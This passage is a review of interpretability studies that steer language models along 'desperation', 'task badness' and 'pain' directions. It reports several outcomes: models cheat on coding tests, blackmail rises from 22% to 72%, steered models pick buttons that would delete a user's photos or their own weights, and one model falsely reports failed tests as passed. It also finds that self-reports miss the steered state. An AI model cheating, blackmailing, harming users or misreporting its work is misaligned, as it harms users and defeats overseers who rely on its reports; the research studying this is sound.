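The effect varied across models and tasks. Steering could also raise or lower Gemma-4-31B's cheating on the coding tasks, but neither desperation nor task badness affected its behavior on a business task where it could copy a competitor's work. The instructions didn't make clear whether opening the competitor's file was allowed, and Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that task badness matters only when a model knows it is cheating. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting task badness reduced cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it didn't increase cheating. The doses used in Qwen were about ten times larger than the natural rise before a cheat, so ordinary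 changes in task badness probably explain only part of ordinary cheating.

### Desperation or a desperate situation

Peiris offers another explanation for why the model can cheat while sounding composed. The model may represent its situation, such as an agent running out of options, and continue in whatever way suits that situation. Because people describe such situations in emotional language, a "desperate" direction would partly align with the representation of the situation without driving the behavior.

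Peiris's main evidence comes from Anthropic's system card (a safety report) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one set of tests, steering with positive emotion directions made destructive actions more common, and steering with negative ones made them less common. This does not fit a simple account in which negative emotions cause bad behavior. A "perfectionist" direction reduced destructive actions just as a "paranoia" direction did, though perfectionism is a personality trait rather than an emotion. Peiris thinks both directions put the model in a situation that calls for care.

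Another of Peiris's examples is weaker, because people are often pleased with proofs that turn out to be wrong. While the model was working on an unprovable statement, its desperation reading rose, then fell once it settled on a trivial approach. Its readings for "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds this anomalous for an emotion, since the model had achieved nothing.

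Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split task badness into a mood part, which can be built from 53 emotion directions, and a task part, which is what remains. Subtracting the mood part reduced cheating from 97% to 33%, while subtracting an equally large task part reduced it only to 70%. This seems to suggest that emotion affects cheating more than the situation does. However, the emotion directions come from stories, and characters in desperate stories tend to be in desperate situations, so the mood part may also represent the situation. A better test would use directions built from stories in which two characters react to the same situation, one desperately and one calmly.

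Peiris's explanation, like Zare's objection, is compatible with the internal-state account. But if the model is representing a situation, it's less surprising that it can cheat without sounding upset.

### The two-function critique

Goldenberg and Gross argue that emotions have two functions: they interpret situations, and they reorganize how a person processes information and acts. They think Anthropic's findings partly support the first function, because Claude's representations respond to context. But they object that Anthropic found one consistent pattern per emotion, whereas in brain imaging the same emotion looks different across people and occasions. This objection seems weak to me, because averaging over many stories always produces a single direction, however much the individual cases vary.

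They call the evidence for the second function mixed, although they find no narrowed attention, faster decisions or shifted motivation in Claude. To change their minds, they would need to see lasting changes in attention, processing speed, and the type and likelihood of responses, with several systems affected at once. They don't require a body or conscious feelings, and they accept that a frightened crowd can have a collective emotion.

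Some of this demand is fair, and existing experiments already partly meet it. Blackmail rising from 22% to 72% is a large change in the likelihood of a response. In Qwen, steering also changed persistence in a way that looks a lot like a shift in motivation. With task badness subtracted, runs that didn't cheat kept submitting honest fixes until they reached the limit. With it added, the model noticed the contradictory tests just as often but gave up on honest fixes sooner.

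Processing speed has to be defined differently for a language model, because a model does a fixed sequence of computations for each token and being "afraid" can't make it skip any. But it can write more or fewer tokens before acting. Peiris reports that emotion directions changed how much Mythos Preview deliberated, and that negative ones made it deliberate more. That counts as a change in decision speed, although Goldenberg and Gross expect fear to speed up decisions about threats.

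Attention is easier to test than they imply. The model recalculates how much each token draws on earlier ones, despite their objection that each run has a fixed structure. Researchers could compare how much a steered and an unsteered model draw on threatening words. The nearest existing evidence comes from subtracting twice as much task badness from Qwen, which then repeatedly reported failed tests as passed in 13 of 20 runs. Its maths score also fell by 5.8 points at that strength, so the false reports may reflect damage to the model rather than a change in what it attends to.

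Goldenberg and Gross also say that an emotion should outlast a reflex and fade when the situation resolves. Task badness in Qwen roughly fits. It rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the size of the residual stream over the ten turns before a cheat, then fell to 0.8% by the end of the run. In runs without cheating, it remained at 5.6%. The model could be recomputing this value from the transcript each turn, but requiring an emotion to persist apart from the text would rule out most of what an ordinary language model can do.

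Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested this stricter version in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. A model first wrote about two meaningless "zones" without steering. The researchers then had it reread the text, steering it towards a positive or negative state only during the passages about one zone. They switched the steering off and asked which zone it preferred. The words were identical in every condition, so only the model's stored computations from the earlier text (the KV cache) could carry the effect. More positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone, while steering in random directions had much smaller effects, centred near zero. The effect was robust in five of seven models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B.

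So a steered state can influence later choices without any trace in the words. But it may not be the model's own mood. The effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit. The steering also had just as much effect on the model's predictions about what someone who had never visited either zone would choose. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the model treats the valence as a property of the zone, which is closer to remembering that a place is unpleasant than to still being upset about it.

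## Steering a pain direction and the choice of harmful options

Steering towards desperation changed what Claude and Qwen did, but the blackmail experiment had no random-direction control, and most of the replications were small. A study of pain has better controls, partly because outside researchers reanalysed its first version. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) extracted a "pain" direction from 25 open-weight models and added it to three of them while each chose between two buttons. The steered models often pressed the button that deleted a user's photos of their children, even when the other button only turned on a lamp.

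In their paper, Tagliabue and colleagues at first thought the models were harming people to relieve their own pain. Euronews' *Can AI feel pain?* (2026) reported that models had harmed users to escape a pain-like state. By the paper's third version, the researchers had dropped that explanation but kept the finding that the models chose harmful options.

### Separating pain from other unpleasant states

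The pain sentences covered physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain. Cognitive pain included the frustration of failing repeatedly. Each sentence ended with "I feel:", and the researchers recorded the model's activations at the last token. They did the same for control sentences, which described things such as fear, other negative emotions, bad events in the world and bodily sensations that don't hurt. They also had separate sentences about sadness, numbness, arousal and neutral topics.

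Let $d$ be the difference-of-means direction between the pain and control sentences. Control sentences also differ from one another, in ways that have nothing to do with pain. Let $u_1, \dots, u_k$ be the main axes along which they differ, enough of them to cover up to half of the variance. The pain direction is what remains of $d$ without those axes:

$$v = d - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (d \cdot u_i)\,u_i.$$

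In every model, a random pain sentence scored higher on the pain direction than a random control sentence 91% to 100% of the time. With averages of ordinary word vectors, the figure was 84% to 88%, so most of the separation could come from vocabulary.

The pain direction also seemed distinct from fear and negative emotion, with average similarities of 0.12 and 0.21. The method partly ensures this by subtracting an average that includes sentences about fear and negative emotion. When the researchers compared every emotion with neutral sentences instead, the similarities rose to 0.58 and 0.77, and pain was closer to negative emotion than fear was. So the pain direction is roughly what is left of a general unpleasantness after the subtraction removes most of what pain shares with other bad states.

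### Harm to the model and suffering in the user

People can think about someone else's pain without being in pain themselves, so Tagliabue and colleagues tested whether the pain direction distinguishes harm to the model from suffering in the user. They wrote 420 short conversations. In some, the user insulted, gaslit or threatened the model. In others, the user described their own grief, abuse or illness. The rest were neutral. The readings below are averages across the 25 models, in standard deviations from each model's mean.

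| Conversation | Pain | Fear | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm aimed at the model | +0.43 | +0.16 | +0.23 |
| User suffering | −0.60 | +0.38 | +0.29 |
| Neutral | −0.35 | −0.74 | −0.79 |

The pain reading is higher when the user harms the model, and the fear reading is higher when the user suffers. A single level of distress that raised both readings couldn't explain this crossover. But both readings are internal, so the crossover separates two emotion representations from each other rather than a model's words from its choices.

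"Pain" may also be the wrong name for this direction. Conversations with users who had migraines, broken arms or kidney stones produced the lowest reading of all 21 types (−1.43), below casual chat. Gaslighting produced the highest (+0.85). Shutdown threats raised the fear reading much more than the pain reading (+0.70 compared with +0.23).

The pain direction responds more strongly to insults aimed at the model than to insults users aim at themselves. When the researchers changed "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot", the pain reading fell by about 0.4 to 0.5, while fear fell by only about 0.2. The pain reading also depends on what users say to the model, since it was −0.03 for praise and sympathy.

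Berg said the models seemed to respond strongly only to their own "pain", according to Lake (2026) in *Researchers found a ‘pain’ signal inside AI models*. Salvaggio (2026), in *What the ‘AI Torture Chamber’ Debate Got Wrong About the Research*, raises the less dramatic possibility that the direction tracks harm to whoever speaks next, which in these conversations was always the model.

The researchers' follow-up tests fit Salvaggio's suggestion. They had the assistant insult the user instead, and took the reading just before the user's reply. The gap between harm and suffering barely changed, at 0.98 compared with 1.07. The gap also remained when the model was supposed to be a nurse, a talking teapot or a masochist. When the user presented the insults as dialogue from a book, the gap in the raw readings shrank to about a fifth of its size. But the models may not have fully adopted the characters.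 Ferrara also later found that the preference for harm to the model depends on the layer.

### How the button task works

The behavioral experiments used Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The original models were hard to test because the 32B model answered all eight questions about its state by denying that it had feelings, and the 72B model pressed a button in only about one trial in ten. So the researchers trained a low-rank adapter for each model on 1,684 examples that discouraged such denials. None mentioned buttons or pain.

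In each trial, a system prompt tells the model that it has two buttons and will talk to a human. The user then sends a message, which may be friendly, neutral or a harmful request. The model must then answer with exactly one button name, such as "guitar" or "piano". In most trials the prompt describes what each button supposedly does, but the buttons don't delete anything. After any press, the model receives only the word "Done."

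The original experiment had four arms, with the same prompts in each:

- The researchers steer the model towards pain, and pressing the "relief" button turns the steering off.
- They steer it towards pain, but the relief button does nothing.
- They steer it in a random direction of the same length, and the relief button turns the steering off.
- They don't steer it.

Most of the original relief buttons also had a harmful effect. For example, one would relieve the model's pain but delete the user's poems and the photos of their children, while the alternative was a switch connected to nothing. The 32B model chose the harmful button first in 55% of trials with pain steering, 15% with random steering, and 0% without steering.

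The later experiments removed the promise of relief and added other emotions. The table below shows the percentage of the 32B model's first choices that were for the first option.

| Choice | Unsteered | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0 | 13 | 3 | 59 | 75 |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 83 |
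| Delete the user's photos, or delete their spam | 0 | 19 | 16 | 61 | 94 |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1 | 15 | 15 | 36 | 88 |
| Carry out a harmful request, or decline | 9 | 41 | 34 | 58 | 60 |
| Send a false answer, or an accurate one | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The lamp comparison is the best evidence that the effect is specific to pain. Steering towards sadness led the model to delete the photos almost as often as steering towards pain did when the other button did nothing, but rarely when the other button turned on a lamp. It's unclear why the lamp makes so much difference to a model steered towards sadness.

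The effect on carrying out harmful requests was much less specific to pain, since steering toward sadness had nearly the same effect and even random steering raised the rate to 41%. Under pain steering, the model chose a lamp or a sincere compliment less often than it did without steering, so the steering didn't make it prefer eventful options in general.

The steered 32B model wasn't generally confused. It answered 138 of 200 factual questions correctly, compared with 137 without steering and 138 with random steering. It also answered 99.6% of simple two-option questions correctly.

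The 72B model's accuracy on those simple questions, by contrast, fell from 100% to 76.5% under pain steering. It also deleted the photos about as often under sadness steering (54%) as under pain steering (51%) when the alternative did nothing. Because the steering had clearly damaged the model's ability to choose between two answers, its button choices are weak evidence about pain.

### Rerunning the lamp comparison without the adapter

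The adapter may be the cause, because training a model to stop denying feelings might also make it act on them. Ferrara tested this by running the lamp comparison on two sizes of Qwen, with and without their adapters.

| Model | Unsteered | Random | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B with adapter | 0.0 | 7.7 | 15.8 | 83.4 |
| 32B without adapter | 0.0 | 22.5 | 29.2 | 80.2 |
| 7B with adapter | 1.7 | 15.3 | 7.2 | 29.5 |
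| 7B without adapter | 1.7 | 28.2 | 19.8 | 44.3 |

These figures are percentages of trials in which the model deleted the photos rather than turn on the lamp. The adapter isn't responsible for the effect, because steering along the pain direction without it still led to many more deletions than steering along the sadness direction or a random one. The random direction did have a larger effect without the adapter than with it. The effect of pain is weaker in the smaller model, and nobody has shown it outside the Qwen family.

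### Why relief doesn't explain the choices

Animals in pain will sometimes work for a painkiller or accept a drawback to get one, and the button task was modelled on such experiments. The original case for relief-seeking relied on what the models did after their first press. On the buttons with harmful consequences, the two larger models pressed the same button again in 88–97% of trials if the first press hadn't turned off the steering. If it had, they pressed again in 24–72% of trials, somewhat as if they had got the relief they were seeking.

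But almost the same thing happened with random directions. In the 32B model, the difference between the fake and working buttons was 58 percentage points under pain steering and 52 points under random steering. If steering makes a model choose the harmful button, turning the steering off should mostly restore the model's ordinary choices, whether or not the steering was anything like pain.

The model also chose the harmful button without a promise of relief, and if anything, the promise made it less likely to do so. In 75% of trials, it pressed a button that only deleted the photos. The rate was 55% with an added promise to relieve the model's own pain, and 62% with a promise to relieve the user's.

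In the simplest test, the 32B model chose between a harmless relief button and a switch connected to nothing. It chose the relief button in 86% of trials without steering, 81% with random steering, and 56% with pain steering. If pain steering had produced a drive to escape pain, that rate should have risen.

Tagliabue and colleagues report that Allchin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in an independent replication and extension, *Steering, Not Relief-Seeking*. That paper analysed the first version of the experiment, in which relief was still the main explanation.

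Other tests also found no relief-seeking. In one, each press of an unlabelled button slightly reduced the steering. Over ten turns, the model pressed it 4.2 times under pain steering, 4.7 times under random steering and 5.0 times without steering. In another test, a different model, OLMo-2 32B, could call a reset tool but wasn't told what the tool did. It used the tool on 2–5% of turns under pain steering and 7–9% under random steering.

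These tests could have missed an effect, since the model could only learn what a button did by noticing a change in its own state. Even after a press, the earlier part of the conversation still carried the effects of steering. However, in archived runs of the reset test, which Berg and Kaiser designed, models removed a "negative valence" direction on 21–35% of turns. The runs aren't directly comparable, but they suggest the reset test can detect relief-seeking when it exists.

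### A pull towards the harmful button

If the model wasn't seeking relief, it might have preferred harm. To test for that preference, the researchers asked the 32B model which of two buttons would be better to press and, in a separate question, which would be worse. Without steering, it always called the harmless button better and the harmful one worse. With pain steering, it picked the harmful button for both questions on 52% of prompts, but it never called the harmful button better and the harmless one worse.

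The steered model tends to name the harmful button whatever the question is, so it doesn't have a consistent preference for harm. It answers simple two-option questions with 99.6% accuracy, so this tendency isn't a general inability to answer such questions.

The pain direction may represent harm and loss, so that adding it makes the model more likely to name a button whose description involves either. This would explain why the question makes so little difference. It doesn't easily explain why fear has so little effect, or why the model almost never chose to send the user a false answer. A button that restores the user's deleted photos would be a good test. If the model chose that button too, the mention of loss might matter more than the harm.

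### How unusual the pain direction is

Random directions vary widely in their effects, so the researchers tested 100 more on the 32B model. They used four comparisons, none of which promised relief. In three, the model chose between deleting the photos and either doing nothing, turning on a lamp, or deleting spam. In the fourth, it chose between deleting its own weights and turning on a lamp. The typical random direction produced the harmful choice in 5–21% of trials, while the pain direction produced it in 76–94%. At most 5 of the 100 random directions matched the pain direction on any one comparison.

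The original relief-button experiment, which made the headlines, gives much less convincing evidence for an effect of pain than the later comparisons. Across five of the buttons, the model chose harm in 44% of trials when steered with the pain direction, compared with 22% for the median random direction, and 22 of the 100 random directions led to harm at least as often as pain did. For the button that made the model's next answer worse, the rate under pain steering was close to the median for random directions.

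These random vectors were as long as the pain vector, but they may not have disrupted the model equally. The mismatch is probably small, because in the 7B and 8B models where Ferrara matched disruption directly, the random vectors needed to be 0.94 to 1.31 times as long as the pain vector.

The order of the buttons is a bigger problem. In Ferrara's rerun without the adapter, the steered 32B model pressed the relief button that deleted photos in 92% of trials when the prompt described it first, but in only 16% when the prompt described it second. The average is 54%, close to the 50% that a model would get by always choosing the first button. Order can't explain the later deletion rates of 83% and 94% as easily, because always choosing the first button would produce only 50% when both orders are equally common.

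The effect also depends on keeping the steering strength within a narrow range. At half the usual strength, most choices were close to those of the unsteered model. Among the harmful choices, self-deletion changed the most, rising from 5% to 15%.

At 1.5 times the usual strength, the effect of button order reversed. The model chose the button that deleted the photos in 40% of trials when it came first, down from 95% at the usual strength, and in 71% when it came second. The usual strength is therefore near the upper limit at which the model's choices make sense, and a slight change in strength could change the results considerably.

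### Insults without steering

Real insults also activate the pain direction, but they didn't lead the 32B model to choose the button that deleted the photos. Tagliabue and colleagues offered it that button, without steering, in 140 conversations where the user gaslit, insulted or dismissed it. It chose the button in 0 of 560 trials.

If the trials were independent, this result would put the true rate below about 0.5%. Repeated trials from the same conversation aren't fully independent, so the real upper limit is somewhat higher. Even so, insults affect this choice far less than steering does.

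The simplest explanation is that steering affects the model much more strongly than anything in a conversation does. Ferrara estimates that the vector added to the 32B model without its adapter was about 0.74 times as long as a typical activation. Deleting someone's family photos is also such an extreme choice that the test has a floor effect. Repeated rejection made Gemma open a forbidden answer key more often, so insults might affect milder choices in Qwen too.

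The researchers also tried the reverse of steering. They changed each model's weights so that it could no longer write anything along the pain direction, then gave it 100 hostile conversations. In 24 of the 25 models, the replies were essentially the same as before. The exception was Gemma 2 2B, which took the hostility as a joke in 17 of 100 replies with the main pain direction removed, and in 26 with both extracted versions removed. It never did so in its original form or with the fear direction removed.

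This is weak evidence that the direction has no natural role, because the unmodified models rarely sounded distressed and removing it could change little. Still, the experiments so far show that a strong artificial push along the direction can cause harmful choices, but not whether ordinary changes along it do.

### Choices with no room for emotional wording

The button task measures a downstream choice but not expressed emotion, because a model that has to answer "guitar" or "piano" can't sound upset or calm. The task therefore can't show whether a model stays composed while choosing harm or whether its tone changes along with its choices.

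In a separate experiment, the researchers measured tone by steering all 25 models towards pain and giving them neutral prompts, such as "I put the receipts in the drawer. I feel:". At low doses, the models wrote that they felt trapped or suffocated. At higher doses, they called themselves worthless, unloved or a failure, and at the highest dose most of them wrote nonsense or repeated themselves. Their text almost never mentioned the body, even when the researchers used a version of the direction that favours words like "burn" and "wound".

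So the same direction affects both tone and choices, but in different tasks. This fits the internal-state account. To find a dissociation, researchers would have to measure both in the same trial, for example by asking the steered model to write the user a short message after it presses a button. Calm messages at steering strengths that produced many deletions would be a single dissociation.

The model makes its first choice before it has written anything else, so its own gloomy writing can't have caused that choice, and no text-only control is needed. In the coding experiments with Qwen, the steered model often wrote about failure before it cheated, so the writing could have contributed to the cheating.

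Salvaggio points out that the model only wrote the label of a button and never pressed one. This limits what the experiment shows about harm in the real world, especially since the model may have treated the task as hypothetical. But agents also act by writing text, which other software then carries out. A model that names the wrong button in a test might also write the wrong command in a real task, although this would have to be tested.

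These results are hard to explain with the mimicry account, because almost none of the random directions matched the pain direction in the later comparisons. The internal-state account fits better, though not perfectly. Under that account, the model should make choices that suit the emotion, and deleting a stranger's photos instead of turning on a lamp isn't an obvious response to pain.

### Representing pain and being in pain

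A doctor can think about a patient's pain without being in pain, and Zare's objection about emotion concepts applies the same distinction to models. The researchers built their direction from sentences about pain, so it unsurprisingly represents pain in some sense, but it is harder to tell whether it also functions like pain.

Changing the model's text isn't enough to show this. Salvaggio compares the experiment to one from 2024, in which Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and Claude began responding as if it were the bridge, even though it wasn't.

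Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that steering might make the model play a character who is in pain. The direction might instead represent a concept reserved for the model's own pain, which still wouldn't be the same as a pain-like state.

Relief-seeking would have helped distinguish being in pain from thinking about pain, because only being in pain gives an animal a reason to make it stop. The researchers now suggest that the direction may resemble the passive response of animals that can't escape. Such animals may stop trying, even when an exit becomes available. This interpretation fits the steered models' talk of worthlessness and failure, and their lower interest in free relief.

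One weakness of the comparison is that animals in the classic experiments gave up after they had been unable to stop repeated electric shocks, while the steered models showed less interest in relief on their *first* choice, before any attempt to get relief had failed. And if both seeking relief and ignoring it count as signs of pain, the button task can't provide evidence against pain. Researchers could run a fairer test by comparing models that had previously been able to turn off the steering with models that hadn't, and predicting in advance that only the second group would give up.

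## Asking a steered model what state it is in

Ferrara added the pain direction while models worked on neutral tasks, then asked the models whether anything had changed. They almost never reported pain, even after writing answers that sounded distressed.

Self-report is the easiest evidence about a model's state to collect. Ferrara notes that both welfare assessments and safety oversight increasingly rely on it.

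### How the experiment works

The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5 (7B and 32B). Ferrara ran both Qwen models with and without the adapters that discourage them from denying feelings, which makes five versions in all.

In each trial, the model reads one of 120 neutral tasks and writes an answer, with the pain direction added at every token. In a new turn, it has to choose the best description of its state from five options: pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, or nothing. It also states whether anything changed.

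Ferrara worded the question in three ways: telling the model that researchers may have altered its activations, asking whether it noticed an injected pattern, and just asking how it feels right now. In the main runs, the steering covers the task and the model's answer to the task but stops before the question.

A model could answer "pain" for many reasons other than being in a pain-like state, so the experiment includes several comparisons.

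| Comparison | What happens | What it helps to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Sham | The model gets the same question with no steering | A habit of reporting feelings regardless of its state |
| Matched random directions | Meaningless vectors disturb the model's predictions as much as the pain direction does, to within 3% | A reaction to any disturbance |
| Text only | The unsteered model sees its altered answer and gets the same question | A guess based on its own words |
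| Steering kept on | The steering continues through the question and the report | A state that the model can report only while it lasts |
| Another's text | The model, still steered, judges the tone of a neutral passage | Steering that makes everything seem painful |
| Unsteered reader | An unsteered model judges the steered answer as someone else's writing | An answer that shows no emotion |

The doses ranged from 0.3 to 1.5. Tagliabue and colleagues had used about 0.6 in most of their button experiments.

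### What the models reported

In all 17,640 of its reports, Qwen 32B without its adapter answered that nothing had changed. With the adapter, its answers varied more but still never named pain. The two versions combined named pain in 0 of 2,880 trials with pain steering.

The smaller models did almost the same. They named pain in only one of the 36 combinations of three versions, three wordings and four doses. That combination was Llama at the highest dose, asked about an injected pattern. It named pain in 4 of 120 trials, but also in 3 of the same 120 when it saw only the text.

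Zero out of 120 doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If $p$ is the true rate and the trials are independent, the largest value reasonably compatible with no reports satisfies

$$(1-p)^{120} = 0.05,$$

which gives about 2.5%. An effect smaller than that could be missed in any one combination, but it would be tiny compared with the effect of the same direction on choices.

Llama did show a slight sign of detecting a change. At the highest dose, with the same wording, it reported a change in 8 trials where the text-only version didn't, and in no trial did only the text-only version report one. Llama didn't identify the change as pain. This was the only such excess in 108 combinations of model, emotion, wording and dose, so it may well be due to chance.

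To name the state, a model might also need to be in it while it answers. With the steering kept on at a dose of 0.6, 1.9% of reports from Qwen 7B with its adapter named pain, and none from the other four versions did.

At a dose of 1.5, Llama named pain in 37.8% of reports on its own state, but it also named pain in 38.3% of the controls, which were neutral passages attributed to someone else. Qwen 7B behaved similarly. When asked how it felt, it wrote that it was worthless and a fraud, and when asked about a neutral passage on a kitchen table, it wrote "If I'm alone, I'm worthless". At this dose the steering affects almost anything the model writes, so even a real report would be hard to detect.

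### Distress in the text but not in the report

The unsteered reader's judgments show that the steered answers weren't just bland at the highest dose. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the reader saw pain or sadness in the pain-steered answers, and the percentage in which the steered model reported pain.

| Model | Reader: pain | Reader: sadness | Self-report: pain, steering off during question | Self-report: pain, steering on during question |
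|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 24 | 6 | 1 | 38 |
| Qwen 7B | 25 | 73 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen 7B with adapter | 79 | 19 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen 32B | 20 | 48 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen 32B with adapter | 15 | 53 | 0 | 4 |

The reader named pain in 15% to 79% of cases, depending on the version. It named pain or sadness in 68% to 98% of the Qwen answers and 30% of the Llama answers. When the steering stopped before the question, the models that had written those answers named pain in at most 1% of trials.

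This is a single dissociation between expressed emotion and self-report. Anyone reading the answers could see the distress, so the emotion wasn't hidden. Monitoring the tone of the answers would often have caught it, but relying on the model's self-reports would have missed it.

It's hard to rule out completely that changing the self-report takes stronger steering than changing the tone. But at a strength of 1.5, the models are already close to incoherent when the steering stays on, so any such threshold would probably be too high for them to answer the question at all.

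Some of the gap comes from the question rather than the steering. When unsteered models were given their own distressed answers and asked to describe their own state, they named pain in only 5 of 1,800 trials. They recognised the distress far more often when the same kind of text was attributed to "another person" and the question was about its tone. Ferrara changed both the supposed writer and the subject of the question. Asking a model about the tone of its *own* answer would separate their effects.

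Self-reports also did not match choices. After some of the button trials, Ferrara asked the models what had changed. Qwen 32B without its adapter did not name pain in any of its 1,212 reports after pain steering, including 373 that followed a harmful choice.

In Qwen 7B without its adapter, adding the pain direction back made the model report pain less often. After a harmful choice, it named pain in 15.2% of trials when it saw only the transcript, and in 5.8% when the direction was also present. The model probably got the word from the button descriptions, which mention pain.

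Those trials offered relief from pain, but sadness steering caused harmful choices about as often as pain steering did, so the lamp comparison is still the better evidence that the effect on choices is specific to pain. The same direction therefore affects the model's behavior but barely changes its reports about itself.

### Why the models didn't report it

#### Trained denial

The models might be giving the stock denial of feelings they learned in training, in which case the adapters should have helped. When asked about an injected pattern, Qwen 7B with its adapter stopped saying "nothing" and reported "a pattern with no emotional character" in 90% to 96% of trials. But it did this in every condition, including without steering, so the adapter had replaced one stock reply with another.

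But the adapters may not remove every kind of trained denial. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports that safety training makes models less likely to attribute minds to themselves, animals and natural objects, and that removing the direction associated with refusing requests reverses this.

Ferrara found little overlap between the pain direction and a rough version of a refusal direction, with similarities of at most 0.10. This doesn't show how the model would answer if someone removed the refusal direction before asking the question. Ferrara also cites other researchers who found features inside a model that suppress claims of detection by default. The low overlap makes a stock denial less likely but doesn't rule it out.

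#### Lost information

The effect of the steering might fade before the model forms its report, so Ferrara trained a probe on the activations at the last token before the report. The probe distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy across the five versions. The same method reached 58% to 77% when given only the altered text, so most of the information came from the steering itself.

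Information about the steering also remains at the final layer, where a probe could tell apart seven conditions (no steering, five named directions and a random one) with 99.5% accuracy in Llama and 84% in Qwen 7B. The model may not use this information, though.

#### A default answer of "nothing"

A cautious model might choose "nothing" unless the evidence is overwhelming, so Ferrara removed that option and made the 7B and 8B models choose between two labels, such as pain and sadness. None of their choices shifted significantly towards pain or sadness compared with the text-only version.

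The probabilities behind the answers follow much the same pattern as the answers themselves. In Llama, steering towards joy nearly tripled the probability of the "joy" option, and steering along a direction for the ocean raised the probability of the "ocean" option about ninefold. The altered text accounts for some of these increases. Steering towards pain changed the probability of the "pain" option by about 1%.

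So caution can explain why a model says "nothing", but it can't explain why pain doesn't gain ground when the model has to guess.

#### No learned link from state to report

Models learn from text to describe other people's emotions, but ordinary training does little to teach them which words match their own activations. Ferrara tested whether they could learn this by training a small adapter on 80 tasks. The text was identical in every condition, so the models could answer correctly only by using the difference in their activations. On 40 new tasks, the trained models named the correct condition every time. Without the training, they never named pain, sadness or fear.

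This shows that the answer was available and that the test could detect a correct report. But the training may have created a new ability rather than brought out one that the untrained models had but didn't use.

In a further test, Ferrara trained Qwen 7B to report six directions, including pain and fear, and then tested it on five others. It named those correctly in 0% to 6% of trials. It called sadness "pain" every time and anger "fear" in 70% of trials. Llama never named a new direction correctly. The models seem to have learned labels for particular directions and applied the nearest label to anything similar.

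However, the training never rewarded the five missing labels, so it may have taught the models to avoid them. When asked simply how it felt, a question it hadn't been trained on, Qwen named anger correctly in 51% of trials. A missing link is the most likely of the four explanations, but this result makes it less certain.

### Where sadness and fear left traces

The models reported some other states slightly better than pain. With the steering kept on, Ferrara compared how often each model named the injected emotion when describing itself and when judging someone else's neutral passage. There were 20 comparisons for sadness and fear, and in these six the rate was clearly higher for the model itself:

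| Model | Injected emotion | Dose | About itself | About another's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | Fear | 1.5 | 37.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen 7B with adapter | Fear | 0.6 | 11.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen 32B | Fear | 1.5 | 15.8% | 0% |
| Qwen 32B | Sadness | 1.5 | 43.9% | 28.3% |
| Llama 8B | Sadness | 1.5 | 5.3% | 0.8% |
| Llama 8B | Fear | 0.6 | 1.7% | 0% |

Chance alone should produce at most about one such result in 20 comparisons, so some of these differences are probably real. But two comparisons showed a clear difference in the opposite direction, with the model naming sadness less often about itself. For pain, the only clear difference was 2.2 percentage points, in Qwen 7B with its adapter.

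In Qwen 7B, steering towards joy, calm, the ocean or music also often raised the probability of the matching label more than that of any other label, beyond what the altered text explained. It seldom changed the model's answer. Steering towards pain or sadness never raised the probability of the matching label in this way, and neither did any steering in Llama.

As in the tests by Tagliabue and colleagues, the steered text sounded more like self-reproach than pain. Ferrara had Llama complete neutral prompts ending in "I feel:", and none of the 160 completions contained a word for physical pain. Words such as "guilty", "stupid" and "worthless" appeared in 9 of 10 completions at a dose of 0.6, although about half of these were in lists the model had made up, such as quiz options. A model in a state of self-reproach might reasonably not call that state pain. This could explain the forced choices,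 but an answer of "nothing changed" would still be false.

*On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a less strict test on Qwen 2.5 models. The researchers steered one layer at a time and had the model choose its current emotion from seven labels. The number of layers for which the intended label ranked first varied with steering strength, reaching at most 29 of 88 for anger and happiness, 19 for sadness and 7 for fear. Fear did worst or nearly worst in this test, but it left some of the clearest traces in Ferrara's experiment. In some of the successes, steering may also have directly biased the choice of word, as it did when Llama identified pain in neutral passages.

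Martorell and Bianchi, in *Don't Ask* (2026), found that asking a model to rate its state shifts that state, as Ferrara acknowledges. A weak state might therefore change before the model can report it. This is a less convincing explanation for the pain results, because the probe could still read the condition just before the report.

### Whose pain the direction represents

The makers of a modified Qwen model have argued that the direction only indicates that a text is about pain. If so, there is no reason to expect a model steered with it to report being in pain. Tagliabue and colleagues think the direction responds to harm aimed at the model itself. Ferrara tested both claims.

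Part of the evidence comes from matched sentences about pain in the first and third person. Directions built from the two sets were fairly similar (0.63 to 0.73), so most of what they encode is pain in general. But first-person pain extended about twice as far along the direction as third-person pain, and changing the pronoun in the control sentences made much less difference, so the direction also encodes some information about who is in pain.

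Ferrara also presented each of 20 insults and threats in three ways. The user either said it to the assistant, planned to say it to a coworker, or had heard it from a partner. Neutral requests presented in the same three ways served as baselines.

Insults aimed at the assistant raised the pain reading by 4 to 10 standard deviations at the late layers where Tagliabue and colleagues built their directions. This contradicts the claim that such insults don't affect the reading. But the same insults raised it even more when they targeted the coworker or the user.

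The order changes with depth. Ferrara rebuilt the direction at every layer and counted the layers where harm to the assistant clearly produced the highest reading:

- In Llama 8B, this happened in 3 of 32 layers.
- In Qwen 7B, it happened in 6 of 28 layers.
- In Qwen 32B, it happened in 15 of 64 layers, mostly between layers 8 and 19.

Tagliabue and colleagues took their readings at middle layers. At those layers, harm to the assistant ranked first in Qwen 7B but tied with harm to the coworker in the other two models, so their claim holds only at some layers. They also made a different comparison, between harm to the model and suffering that a user described, and Ferrara's test used only 20 sentences.

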